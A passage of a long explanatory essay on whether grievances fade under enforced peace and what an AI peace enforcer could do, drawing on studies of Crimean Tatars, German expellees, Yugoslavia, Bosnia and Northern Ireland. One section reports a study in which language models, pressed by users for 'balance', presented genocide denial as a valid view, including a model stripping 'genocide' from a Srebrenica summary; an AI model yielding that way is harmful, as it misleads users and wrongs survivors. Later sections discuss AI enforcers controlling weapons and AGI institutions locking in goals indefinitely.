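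The Crimean Tatars provide stronger evidence of transmission within families. In May 1944 the Soviet government deported about 200,000 of them to Central Asia and other parts of the Soviet Union. Estimates of the share who died from hunger and disease within three years range from 27 to 46 percent. The survivors could not return to Crimea until 1989. Lupu and Peisakhin (2017), in *The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations*, surveyed several generations of Crimean Tatars in 2014. Starvation and disease had killed deportees indiscriminately, so the researchers could compare families that had suffered more with families that had suffered less.

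Seventy years later, the descendants of the Crimean Tatars who had suffered most identified more strongly with their ethnic group, were more hostile to Russia and participated more in politics, but were no more likely to hold radical religious views. The Crimean Tatars' long campaign to return relied mainly on petitions and demonstrations, so even a strongly felt inherited grievance need not lead to violence.

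### Does the risk of war fall with time?

Some of the evidence that grievances fade comes from studies of how long peace lasts after civil wars. If people gradually stopped caring about a dispute, each year of peace should make another war less likely. *Post-Conflict Risks* (Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom, 2006) examined 68 periods of peace, 31 of which ended in another war. The risk of a new war was 23 percent over the first four years, or about 6 percent a year. For countries that stayed at peace that long, it was 17 percent over the next six years, or about 3 percent a year.

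This decline could have been due to chance. Earlier work by Collier and Hoeffler had found that the risk fell over several decades, but the newer study concluded that no part of the first ten years was safe. In *Peace on quicksand*, Dahl and Høyland retested the study as published in 2008, using a different database of conflicts and 12 different definitions of when a war starts and ends. In all 12 versions, the risk was 26 to 80 percent lower after the fourth year, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. Two of the study's other findings, that economic growth and UN peacekeeping reduced the risk, did not hold up in any version.

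The risk of another civil war probably does fall with time, but not necessarily because grievances fade. Collier and colleagues doubted that grievances were the main cause of civil wars. They argued that rebellions happen where they are feasible, and that a war leaves behind rebel organizations and stocks of weapons that make the next one easier to start. As commanders grow old and their fighters find other work, the risk could fall even if the grievances remain.

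Repression may have a similar effect. In the same study, countries with highly autocratic governments had a 25 percent risk of another war within ten years, compared with 62 percent for other countries. A repressive government can keep people from fighting without reducing their grievances, as Moscow did in Ukraine.

### Why the survivors look safer

The average risk can also fall when no individual country becomes any safer. Suppose 100 truces begin in the same year. Half are fragile, with a 20 percent chance of failing each year, and half are solid, with a 2 percent chance. These chances never change. Because the fragile truces fail sooner, the ones that remain are increasingly the solid ones:

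| Years of peace | Truces remaining | Share that are fragile | Average risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 62 | 27% | 7% |
| 10 | 46 | 12% | 4% |
| 20 | 34 | 2% | 2% |

A researcher who could not tell the two kinds of truce apart would see the risk fall from 11 percent to 2 percent and might conclude that the disputes had faded with time. Controlling for income, type of government and other measurable differences reduces this problem but does not remove it, because nobody can measure everything that makes a truce fragile.

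If one of these truces lasted 20 years without enforcement, it would almost certainly be a solid one. If an AI stopped every attack, however, survival would no longer be evidence that a truce was solid. None of the 100 truces would fail, so half of them would still be fragile after 20 years. If the AI then stopped working, the average risk of failure in the next year would be 11 percent, the same as at the start. Findings about peace that survived on its own therefore don't show how safe a society becomes after the same number of years under perfect enforcement.

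### The Germans expelled from eastern Europe

The expulsion of Germans from eastern Europe caused one of the clearest examples of a large grievance that lost its force. At the end of the Second World War, the advancing Soviet army and then the governments of Poland, Czechoslovakia and other countries drove about 12 million Germans from their homes. By 1950 around eight million of them lived in West Germany, making up about a sixth of the population. Their organizations renounced revenge that year but insisted on a right to their homeland, and a new party for expellees won 23 percent of the vote in Schleswig-Holstein.

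In a 1951 Allensbach Institute poll, about 80 percent of West Germans said they would not accept the new border with Poland. By 1972 about 60 percent said they accepted it. The party representing Germans expelled from Eastern Europe had lost its last seats in the federal parliament in 1957. Germany confirmed the border by treaty in 1990, over the objections of some expellee leaders, and in 2008 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a group of claims for lost property in Poland.

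The expellees received a good deal of redress in the meantime. They had full citizenship and the vote, and West Germany's economic boom gave most of them work. A 1952 law required other West Germans to pay half the value of the assets they had kept through the war, spread over 30 years, to compensate people who had lost theirs. The countries that had expelled the Germans gave back no land.

East Germany, where about four million expellees settled, provides a rough comparison. The communist government accepted the Polish border in 1950, banned expellee organizations and paid far less compensation. When people could speak freely after 1989, no large movement to recover the lost lands appeared. This suggests that generous payments were not essential. But the East German expellees also had citizenship, homes and work among people who spoke their language, and accepting the border was one of the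 conditions of German reunification.

The expellees did not need full economic equality either. In *The Economic Integration of Forced Migrants*, Bauer, Braun and Kvasnicka (2013) found that in 1971, expellees in West Germany still had substantially lower incomes and were less likely to own a house than people who had been in a similar position before the war.

The claims also weakened because they were hopeless. Retaking the land by force would have meant war with the Soviet Union. The Azerbaijanis who fled the first Karabakh war had better prospects, because their government was growing strong enough to retake their land. Many spent years in tents, dormitories and disused public buildings, and their claim was as strong after 26 years as at the start.

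These cases can't separate the effects of time, redress and hopelessness, because the German expellees experienced all three. The downstream group in the valley would have time, and the AI would make reconquest hopeless, but the AI would not give them new homes or compensation. They could also see their lost farms every day, whereas most of the expellees lived hundreds of kilometres from theirs.

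### What happened in Yugoslavia?

Yugoslavia is the usual example of old hatreds erupting after a strong government had held them down. About a million people died there in the Second World War, many of them killed by other Yugoslavs. Croatia's fascist government, the Ustasha, murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma, and Serb nationalists massacred Muslims and Croats. The communists who took power in 1945 under Josip Broz Tito promoted "brotherhood and unity" and jailed people for nationalist agitation. Tito died in 1980, and the wars that began in 1991 killed about 20,000 people in Croatia and 100,000 in Bosnia. In the popular version of this history, which owes much to Robert Kaplan's travel book *Balkan Ghosts* (1993), communist rule suppressed the hatreds of the 1940s without weakening them, and they resurfaced when it collapsed.

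V. P. Gagnon rejected this account in *The Myth of Ethnic War* (2004). He argued that leaders in Serbia and Croatia provoked violence because popular demands for reform threatened their power and war could silence and divide their opponents. He cited surveys from shortly before the wars in which most people said relations between national groups were good where they lived. Most reservists in Belgrade avoided service when Serbia called them up in 1991.

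John Mueller argues in *The Banality of "Ethnic War"* (2000) that politicians recruited criminals and football hooligans because ordinary men were reluctant to fight. Small bands of these armed men terrorized whole towns. The best-known paramilitary leader, Željko Ražnatović, known as Arkan, was a bank robber who had led the supporters' club of Red Star Belgrade. In Mueller's account, a few thugs could make a war look like a conflict between peoples, because frightened residents fled or turned to armed men from their own group for protection.

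Similarly, James Fearon and David Laitin reviewed case studies from several countries in *Violence and the Social Construction of Ethnic Identity* (2000) and found strong evidence that leaders provoke large-scale ethnic violence to gain or keep power. They found it harder to explain why ordinary people follow leaders into wars that will make the followers worse off.

Memories of the 1940s may be part of the answer. In the years before the war, Serbian media reported at length on the exhumation of people the Ustasha had killed. Serbs in Croatia whose relatives were among the dead had reason to take seriously any warnings about a new Croatian state, even if they got on well with their Croat neighbours. Fearon argued elsewhere that they faced a commitment problem, because Croatia's new government could not convincingly promise to protect them once it was independent and stronger. An old atrocity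 can make such a fear believable even if nobody spent the next 50 years wanting revenge.

Neither Gagnon nor Mueller fully explains why nationalists had so much popular support. In Bosnia's 1990 election, the three main nationalist parties won more than 80 percent of the seats. Many people may have voted for their own group's party only because they expected others to do the same. Criminal gangs also don't explain Srebrenica well, since a regular army murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys there in July 1995.

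Yugoslavia's government also did more than enforce peace. It built a common economy and gave each republic a share of power, and more than one marriage in ten was between people of different nationalities. But it did not allow an open public account of who had killed whom in the war. The case is therefore weak evidence that suppressed hatreds always return, and better evidence that leaders can still use an atrocity that was never openly examined, and that an enforcer needs to watch politicians and armed gangs at least as closely as ordinary neighbours.

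### When the penalties end

Enforcement might make people less trusting. If the upstream farmers leave their neighbours in peace for ten years, the neighbours can attribute this to the farmers' good intentions or to the AI. The more reliable the AI is, the less credit the farmers are likely to get.

Psychologists have tested this idea with small groups and small sums of money. In *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder, van Daele and colleagues (2006) ran three experiments in which some groups faced a penalty for failing to cooperate until the researchers removed it. People who had experienced the penalty trusted the others in their group less than people who had not. The penalty also reduced cooperation where trust had been high at the start.

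Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes a 2002 experiment in which Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found a sharper drop in trust. A player could keep $8 or hand it to a partner, which tripled it to $24. The partner could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. With a binding contract, every player handed over the money. When players learned after two rounds that the partner had rejected the contract, only about 40 percent did so. Among players who never had a contract, about 86 percent handed over the money at the start, and trust did not fall in the third round. But a partner who has just rejected a contract seems to be planning to cheat, which could explain much of the drop. If the AI simply broke down, no one in the valley would be sending that signal.

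Lower trust does not always lead to less cooperation. Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) tested this with 200 participants, mostly students, in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so the group did best if everyone gave everything, while each player did best by giving nothing. During the first five rounds, half the groups had a penalty of 12 points for anyone who gave less than 10. The groups then played five more rounds without the penalty.

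| | Average contribution, rounds 1–5 | Average contribution, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in rounds 1–5 only | 14.1 | 7.7 |
| No penalty | 8.5 | 5.7 |

The penalty raised contributions while it was in force. When it ended, contributions fell by almost half but stayed slightly above those of groups that had never had a penalty. That difference could be due to chance, so the penalty had no clear effect, good or bad, on later cooperation.

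Other experiments give mixed evidence on how enforcement affects cooperation that isn't enforced. Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found in two experiments that cooperation declined after a system of rewards and punishments was removed. A moral appeal worked as well as the system did, and its effects lasted longer. But in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber had groups play two identical games, only one of which had an institution that enforced cooperation. People generally cooperated more in the game without the institution too, by up to 30 to 40 percent of the institution's direct effect. Enforcement can apparently spread cooperative habits as well as weaken trust.

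An AI that enforces peace may also make people feel they cannot do without it. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, found that groups with a penalty system strongly supported keeping it, whatever they learned about how well the group was doing. They were also more pessimistic about achieving the best result for the group. People in the valley might likewise come to fear life without the AI more than they did before it arrived, even if their neighbours had become less dangerous.

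These games are a better guide to how people explain each other's good behaviour than to how former enemies would act. The players have no dead relatives to avenge or stolen land to recover. They live under the penalty for minutes, whereas people in the valley could live under the AI from birth. The players also risk little by trusting one another. In Mizuno and Shimizu's game, a player who gave everything to a group that gave nothing lost 10 yen.

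## What would resolving the grievances take, and does it make peace last?

The AI in the valley gives the downstream group none of the redress that the expelled Germans received, so people would have to resolve the group's grievance themselves. The most ambitious account of how to do this is conflict transformation, which means not only stopping or settling a conflict but changing the relationships, institutions and interests that produce it. There is good evidence that one part of this, giving excluded groups a share of power, makes war less likely. The evidence that former enemies must also reconcile for peace to last is much weaker.

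### Managing, settling and transforming

The AI manages the valley's conflict by containing the violence. The two groups would settle it by signing a treaty that divided the land and paid for the lost farms. They would transform it by changing how they live together. For example, they might elect a joint water board, set up a land court that both groups trusted, and let anyone buy a farm anywhere, until few people cared which group farmed where.

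Scholars differ on where conflict management ends and conflict resolution begins. In Miall's *Conflict Transformation* (2004), conflict management includes settlements that powerful outsiders press on the parties. Conflict resolution is the work of mediators without power, who help the parties look for the needs behind their demands. Miall thinks both can fall short when one side is much stronger, or when the way a society is organized keeps producing the conflict.

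John Paul Lederach, a Mennonite mediator and scholar, began using the term "transformation" in the 1980s. His colleagues in Central America suspected that "resolution" meant getting rid of a conflict while people were raising legitimate issues. *The Little Book of Conflict Transformation* (Lederach, 2014) illustrates the difference with a family quarrel over dirty dishes. The family can agree on who washes up tonight, but if the quarrel is really about respect and power, it will return over another chore, such as laundry. Lederach calls the visible quarrel an episode and the relationship that keeps producing quarrels the epicenter.

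Unlike most peacekeepers, Lederach thinks constructive change sometimes requires people to escalate a conflict nonviolently. He might therefore welcome a strike by downstream labourers, while an AI that treated all unrest as a warning of violence might try to prevent it.

### Needs that people won't trade

Galtung defined violence as whatever keeps people's lives below what they could be. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis was not violence in the eighteenth century, when nobody could have prevented it, but it is today. So the valley's quiet year could still count as violent if children downstream died of a disease that a clinic upstream could cure.

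John Burton put more weight on recognition and identity, which he thought groups would not trade away. He argued in *Conflict Resolution* that people often describe conflicts over these needs in material terms, as when workers who resent their managers demand higher wages. His theory is hopeful in one respect, because recognition is not scarce. The upstream farmers could keep all their fields and still acknowledge that their grandparents drove people out.

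The Lebanese-born political scientist Edward Azar applied similar ideas to more than sixty long conflicts, including those in Lebanon, Sri Lanka and Cyprus. According to Ramsbotham (2005), in *The Analysis of Protracted Social Conflict*, Azar identified four conditions that can produce such conflicts:

- a society divided into communal groups
- unmet needs for security, recognition, political access and economic development
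- a state that one group or coalition dominates
- foreign ties, such as arms supplies or economic dependence, that shape how the state behaves

*Protracted Social Conflict*, an article that applies his theory to Cyprus, lists the effects he expected such conflicts to have on people, including declining physical security and "psychological ossification." The valley AI would prevent the decline in security but might leave people's hostility as rigid as before.

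Burton's claim that "No threat can deter when there are human behavioral needs at stake" is too strong. Soviet Ukraine stayed outwardly loyal after the famine for as long as Moscow could punish dissent, and an AI could physically stop people whom threats did not deter. Burton accepted that if his theory were wrong, societies would have to rely on coercion. But even if he was right about what people need, force could contain them for longer than he thought.

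### Do excluded groups rebel more often?

If Burton and Azar are right, groups that a government shuts out of power should rebel more often than groups it includes. Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug tested this in *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* (2013) with worldwide data on which ethnic groups had a share of executive power. Excluded groups were more likely to fight their governments, and economic disadvantage added to the risk.

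In *Inequality, Culture, and Violence*, Hillesund and Østby (2026) reviewed the many studies of inequality and violence and found that inequality between ethnic or religious groups was consistently associated with civil war, and usually with terrorism, riots and election violence too. Inequality between individuals was not associated with civil war. A country with very rich and very poor citizens is apparently not at special risk of civil war unless some of these groups have more wealth and power than others.

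Most of these studies can't show that exclusion causes rebellion, because governments may exclude the groups they already expect to rebel. Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman addressed this problem in *Who Inherits the State?* (2016) by using differences between British and French colonial rule that influenced which groups held power after independence. Their results suggested that earlier studies had underestimated how much political inclusion reduces conflict.

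In 1964 Galtung argued that the most aggression comes from people who rank low in most respects but high in at least one, such as an educated group with no political power. He thought people at the bottom in every respect were too isolated to organize. If so, a very unequal peace could be calmer than a partly reformed one. Most later evidence suggests otherwise, since civil war is most likely where a group is both poor and excluded from power. But Hillesund and Østby think it is too early to reject Galtung's idea. Excluded groups that are economically better off are more likely to protest peacefully, and one study found that exclusion is especially likely to lead to violence among groups with a certain level of education.

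This disagreement matters to anyone trying to resolve a grievance in stages. If Galtung is right, giving the downstream group good schools but no land or vote could make it more dangerous, whereas the later research implies that each improvement helps by itself. Countries between autocracy and democracy are the most prone to civil war, which also suggests that partial reform can be risky. An AI enforcer could be most useful while reforms are incomplete, because it could prevent violence.

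Preventing a war may also prevent some future grievances. Bircan, Brück and Vothknecht (2017) studied 161 countries and found that income inequality rose during civil wars and usually peaked five to ten years after they ended. It could take two decades or more to fall again. The historian Walter Scheidel has argued that the largest wars instead reduced inequality, because they destroyed fortunes and led governments to tax the rich. If he is right, a permanent peace would remove one of the few forces that have greatly reduced inequality, and societies would have to reduce it through politics instead.

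### Sharing power and keeping promises

In a civil war, excluded groups usually gain a share of power through a peace agreement. Hartzell and Hoddie's *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003) examined 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. Peace was more likely to last when the settlement shared more kinds of power, such as government posts, control of territory, places in the army and economic resources.

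Leaders do not always carry out the agreements they sign. In *From Words to Deeds* (2008), Jarstad and Nilsson found that peace lasted longer where the parties had carried out military and territorial power-sharing. Sharing government posts made no clear difference. Jarstad and Nilsson thought this was because merging armies or giving up territory is a much bigger sacrifice for leaders, so it is better evidence that they mean to keep the peace. Joshi and Quinn's *Implementing the Peace* (2017) looked at whole agreements and found that peace lasted longer when the parties carried out more of their provisions.

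These results are encouraging, but leaders who want peace are more likely to sign a broad agreement and honour it, and an army is easier to reform when nobody is shooting. So the link may exist partly because peace makes agreements easier to implement. An AI enforcer could in principle help separate the effects of peace and implementation, because it would keep the peace whether or not leaders kept their promises. It could also check whether they had withdrawn troops or handed over land.

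### Rebuilding relationships

A power-sharing agreement is mainly a deal between leaders. In *Building Peace*, Lederach (1998) describes a divided society as a pyramid, with a few political and military leaders at the top and local organizers, health workers and refugee leaders at the base. He thinks the best people to start with are often in the middle, such as clergy, academics and business owners. They know both the leaders and the public, often have contacts on the other side, and can compromise without the press calling it surrender.

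Lederach's example is the secret talks in Norway that led to the Israeli-Palestinian agreement of 1993. People with access to the leaders stayed in the same house, ate together and talked for up to eight hours at a time. Senior officials joined them only after seven meetings over five months. Lederach warned that the progress could collapse unless similar work reached the rest of both societies. A Palestinian uprising began in 2000, and the two sides never reached a final agreement. This fits his warning, but the 1993 agreement had also postponed the hardest questions, including borders, refugees and Jerusalem, which good relationships between a few negotiators could not settle by themselves.

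The Norwegian talks would also be hard to repeat in the valley. They depended on secrecy, and the first contacts were illegal for the Israelis who made them. People in the valley would have to trust an AI that watched everyone never to reveal who had met whom.

Experiments with ordinary people have produced limited changes in behavior. Salma Mousa (2020) organized football leagues in northern Iraq for Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. She added three Muslim players to randomly chosen Christian teams and three more Christians to the others. Christians on mixed teams were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, and 34 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later. But they may not have come to trust Muslims outside football, since they were not clearly more likely to visit a restaurant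 in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event.

If the AI kept the valley calm by separating the groups, there would be no mixed teams. If it stopped attacks but let people live and work together, it could make this kind of contact safer than it had ever been.

Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2016) tested a more direct approach in Sierra Leone, where a civil war had ended in 2002. In 100 villages chosen at random from 200, a local organization held ceremonies at which victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators confessed and asked for forgiveness. People in those villages became more forgiving, had wider social networks and contributed more to community projects. They also suffered more depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Both the benefits and the harms were still present 31 months later.

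The study did not measure whether reconciliation prevents war, and civil war has not returned to either group of villages in Sierra Leone. It does show that helping a community recover can seriously harm the people who take part. Longer counselling after the ceremonies might have reduced this harm, but a programme that revives painful memories needs a stronger justification than the hope that talking about them will help.

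### Northern Ireland and Bosnia

Both Northern Ireland and Bosnia have had peace agreements for more than a quarter of a century, and both remain divided.

| | Northern Ireland | Bosnia |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | about 3,500 in three decades | about 100,000 in under four years |
| Settlement | Good Friday Agreement, 1998 | Dayton accords, 1995 |
| Status | part of the UK unless a majority votes to join Ireland | one state with two largely autonomous halves |
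| Government | unionists and nationalists govern together | Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs share the presidency |
| Soldiers | British army ended its operation in 2007 | NATO troops from 1995, replaced by EU troops in 2004 |
| Everyday division | walls between neighbourhoods and mostly separate schools | most areas dominated by one group, and some schools teach groups separately |

The Good Friday Agreement set out how people in Northern Ireland would decide whether it should be British or Irish, leaving the question itself open. Unionists kept the union for as long as most voters wanted it, and nationalists gained a peaceful route to a united Ireland. Other reforms dealt with grievances about discrimination. The Catholic share of the police rose from about 8 percent in 2001 to about a third now. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), the main nationalist armed group, gave up its weapons in 2005.

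The power-sharing government has since been suspended or without ministers for roughly ten years in total, but large-scale violence did not return. This is good evidence that the peace can survive a shock to its institutions. It is less clear that people trust their neighbours. In 2013 the government promised to remove all the peace walls by 2023, but dozens still stand. In a University of Ulster survey in 2012, 58 percent of people living near the walls wanted them to come down now or in the future, but 69 percent thought they were still necessary because of the risk of violence.

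In Bosnia, the authorities returned about 200,000 houses and flats to their pre-war owners, far more than Greek Cypriots have recovered. Owners could choose whether to return, and many sold their homes and stayed where they had settled. The armies that had fought one another merged into a single force by 2006. But Bosnia's leaders still have not agreed on whether they want to share a state, and Bosnian Serb leaders have repeatedly threatened to secede. In 2025 their regional parliament passed laws barring the national police and courts from its territory. The EU sent more troops, and the constitutional court annulled the laws.

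The peace agreement is part of Bosnia's problem. It reserves top offices for members of the three main groups, so politicians can win by frightening their own group and have little reason to appeal to the others. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this system discriminated against Jews and Roma, who could not run for the presidency. More than a decade later, Bosnia's leaders had still not agreed on a change. Northern Ireland's system also rewards parties for representing one side, but it does not bar anyone from office because of their ethnicity.

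It is hard to say how much Bosnia's peace still depends on foreign troops. NATO sent about 60,000, but by early 2022 only about 600 EU soldiers remained, too few to stop a war. They may have mattered mainly as a promise that more would come. Northern Ireland has needed no such force since 2007, but peace was also easier to achieve there. The war in Bosnia killed about ten times as large a share of the population, and Britain and Ireland worked together to support the settlement in Northern Ireland.

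### Could an AI help people agree?

Resolving grievances mostly requires people to talk to each other, and AI can already help them find words they agree on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the best-known test, Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine."

Small groups in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person privately wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements for the group. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the one with the broadest support. Participants then criticized the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

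Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The study had more than 5,000 participants in total, but its human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The results are good evidence that AI can draft a statement that people with different views will support. They are weak evidence that it can settle a war, because no participant had to give up a farm or explain a concession to armed followers.

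Mediators expect AI to have a supporting role. Dialogue Action's *AI & Peacebuilding* (2025), based on consultations with mediators, officials and technology companies, suggests using it to analyze conflicts, propose options and monitor ceasefires. The report argues that people must still build the relationships themselves. This is the opinion of professionals whose own work is at stake, but it fits Lederach's account of the talks in Norway. *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025) also describes early-warning systems and digital negotiation platforms, and warns that powerful actors could use these tools to advance their own interests.

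An AI built to find common ground may also distort the truth to reach it. In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, Kryshtal (2026) tested nine versions of language models from four companies, each in 90 conversations about real conflicts. The models seriously mishandled the conflict, for example by presenting genocide denial as a valid view, in 6 to 47 percent of their conversations. When users pressed for "balance" about documented atrocities, five of the nine failed at least 80 percent of the time. In one conversation, a user asked Grok 4 to make a summary of the Srebrenica massacre more neutral, and it removed the word "genocide" from the title and presented the courts' finding as one view among several.

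These rates are uncertain. Each model was tested on only 15 conversations in which users pressed for balance, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded all the models, including itself. Companies have also released stronger models since. But the problem could be serious for a mediator in Bosnia, where many Serb politicians deny that the massacre was genocide. Survivors might be unable to accept a statement that both sides had agreed to. Lederach wanted reconciliation to combine truth, mercy, justice and peace, and a system that looks only for agreement could easily leave out truth and justice.

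Most mediators cannot force anyone to accept their proposals, but the valley AI would control every weapon in the valley. If it tried to mediate, people might agree out of fear, or refuse a good compromise because it came from the power that kept them from their land. Lederach worked in Nicaragua with a team of local mediators who each had the trust of one side and balanced one another. A separate AI controlled by both groups might come closer to that arrangement than the enforcer could.

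### Is transformation necessary?

Researchers can count deaths, but they have no agreed way to tell when a conflict has been transformed. Galtung's concept of violence is so broad that critics said it covered everything he disliked. The economist Kenneth Boulding objected that it treated poverty like a mugging, although the two have different causes. Christopher Mitchell's *Beyond Resolution* points out that advocates of transformation disagree about what it involves. Without a clear test, advocates can explain any return to war by claiming that the conflict was never really transformed.

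Outsiders can also impose their own idea of a transformed society. Ramsbotham cites Mark Duffield's charge that rich countries use conflict resolution as a gentler form of "riot control" to pacify poor countries and protect the existing order. Ramsbotham calls this a caricature, because Azar himself blamed colonial rule and economic dependence for many conflicts.

Bosnia shows that imposed change can help but also have drawbacks. Since 1997 an international official there, the High Representative, has had the power to make laws and dismiss elected politicians. In 1998 his office introduced car number plates that no longer showed which part of the country a driver came from, and travel between the two halves became much easier. But local leaders could also leave unpopular compromises to the High Representative and blame him for the results.

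Some long periods of peace have not required transformed relations between the two sides. Korea has avoided another full-scale war since 1953 with no reconciliation at all, and Egypt and Israel have kept a treaty that many Egyptians dislike. Deterrence, exhaustion or a clear border can be enough to prevent war. An enforcer that never failed would also be enough, if the only goal were preventing violence.

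Louis Kriesberg's *Conflict Transformation* (2008) sets a more modest standard, under which a conflict can count as transformed even if it continues, as long as the adversaries conduct it more constructively. Northern Ireland has largely met this standard, although its people still disagree about which country they should belong to. The two groups in the valley might also never agree on who owns the land. They could still have a self-enforcing peace if both would rather contest ownership in a court or an election, where each had a real chance of winning, than fight over it.

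## What could an AI enforcer do that human peacekeepers cannot?

By late 2026, machines did much of the monitoring on some ceasefire lines, but people still decided how to respond to violations. On Tiran, an island at the entrance to the strait that Egypt closed in 1967, remotely controlled cameras replaced the international observers in 2022. The cameras can show a warship entering the strait but cannot stop it. An AI enforcer would have to both detect violations and stop them, for decades. Some writers on advanced AI think that it could do so more reliably than any human force, and that even rival great powers might agree to let it.

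### What machines do on ceasefire lines now

A ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine would be difficult to monitor with people alone. The front line is more than 1,000 kilometres long, the buffer zone would probably be 15 kilometres wide, and mines make parts of the area too dangerous to patrol. In *Enabling Peace*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Kemp (2026) recommends combining human monitors with satellites, drones, tethered balloons, radar and sensors that detect explosions from vibrations in the ground and air. He also asks whether cameras like those on Tiran Island could watch the Black Sea. AI could help combine the data. Each authorized drone could transmit a changing digital signature, and any drone without one would set off an alarm.

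Kemp takes many of his warnings from the mission that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe sent to Ukraine in 2014. Fighters shot at or interfered with its cameras and drones. An army risks less by attacking a camera than by attacking a person, and can use the attack to test how the observers will react, so equipment can provoke violence as well as deter it. Better information did little to improve compliance unless the two sides had agreed how to decide who broke the ceasefire and what would happen next. Kemp thinks that monitors in Ukraine would probably lack the authority to shoot down intruding drones.

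Drones also create new ways to break a ceasefire. They are cheap enough for a rogue unit to stage an attack and blame the other side, and jamming does not affect those steered through a fibre-optic cable. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), identifies the challenges drones pose to ceasefires and offers options for mediators and monitors.

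Bosack (2026), in *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems*, reports that South Korea's army has introduced remotely controlled machine guns and grenade launchers into the demilitarized zone and has started to use AI recognition software with the cameras there. The army is shrinking because the population is. It plans to have machines work alongside soldiers at first, then to move operators to a control centre behind the zone, and finally to let the machines run autonomously, with people stepping in only to deal with incidents or problems. The machines would still be one side's weapons, so they would not be an impartial enforcer.

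Bosack, a former deputy secretary of the UN Command's armistice commission, wants a human to control every system in the Korean Demilitarized Zone that can use force. In 2020, a remote-controlled gun there failed to fire when South Korean soldiers tried to use it. A gun that fired by accident, or could not stop firing, would be much more dangerous than one that failed to fire. North Korean soldiers sometimes work in the zone with axes and other tools, which can look like rifles on a thermal camera, and defectors occasionally cross.

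Such mistakes matter more to an enforcer than to a monitor. Suppose the AI in the valley classifies 10,000 movements a day and mistakes one harmless movement in 1,000 for an attack. It would raise about ten false alarms a day, or about 1,000 for each real attack if attacks came once every 100 days. A monitoring system with this error rate would waste a lot of officers' time, but an enforcer would use force against harmless people about ten times a day. The enforcer would have to be far more accurate, or rely on methods such as jamming a weapon, which usually do less harm when the AI is wrong.

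Governments disagree about whether machines should use lethal force at all. In mid-November 2026, about 100 countries tried and failed to start negotiations in Geneva on a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). At a Security Council debate on technology and conflict resolution on 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that people must always keep control over life-and-death decisions, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. An AI that killed on its own judgment would break that principle even if it were impartial, but one that only disabled weapons might not.

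### The case for a lasting AI enforcer

*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes the case for giving an AI far more power than this. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake a dominant one. The essay credits its main idea, that AI could end such traps, to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, and presents the argument as speculative. It has five steps:

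1. Rivals fight, although some deal would almost always suit both better, because they hide information about their strength and cannot trust each other's promises.
2. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes anyone who breaks them. Rival powers have never had a global institution that they trusted with enough force to do the same.
3. An AI that controlled weapons could come with strong guarantees that it would follow a particular set of rules indefinitely.
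4. Rivals who were unsure which of them would win would then do better to give up their armed forces, in exchange for whatever they could get, than to keep competing.
5. The deal would last, because the AI would not die and would have no outside rivals.

The deal could start small and expand, because each side would rather settle a question permanently than leave it open to a future challenge.

The first step is the standard bargaining explanation of war. The second has some support from history, since the American states and the members of the European Union both created an authority over themselves. These precedents are imperfect, because the American states fought a civil war 72 years after their constitution took effect, and the members of the European Union kept their own armies.

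*Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that the argument fails for rivals who value each other's losses, but calls such cases "fairly contrived". They may be contrived for AI systems bargaining over resources, but they are less so for people whose relatives the other side has killed, and the AIs would be bargaining on behalf of people.

The proposed enforcer also differs from the one in the valley because it would uphold terms the rivals had negotiated. Those terms would reflect how much force each side could use at the time, so neither would have much to gain by fighting when the deal began. But only those who control the weapons would need to agree. If the downstream group had hardly any weapons, its neighbours and a foreign power could make a deal that ignored the group's claim to the land. The essay itself warns that leaders could use such a deal to permanently take everything from everyone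 else.

### How rules could outlast people

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defends in more detail the claim that an AI could keep to its rules indefinitely. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One example of such a goal is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

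Human institutions change partly because the people in them retire or die, and their successors want different things. An AI institution could store its goals digitally in many places and use error correction to repair damaged copies, so a local disaster would not erase them. It could also store a complete AI system that could apply the goals to new situations, whereas written laws have to be interpreted by judges, who may disagree.

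An AI could still change as it learned, even with perfect storage. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest several checks. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to a well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original system, brief them in different ways and let them debate. It could also have many systems decide independently, then follow the majority.

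Suppose each system makes the wrong decision once in 100 cases, independently of the others. A majority vote among three would be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and among five about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent. If training had given every copy the same flaw, all five would make the same mistake.

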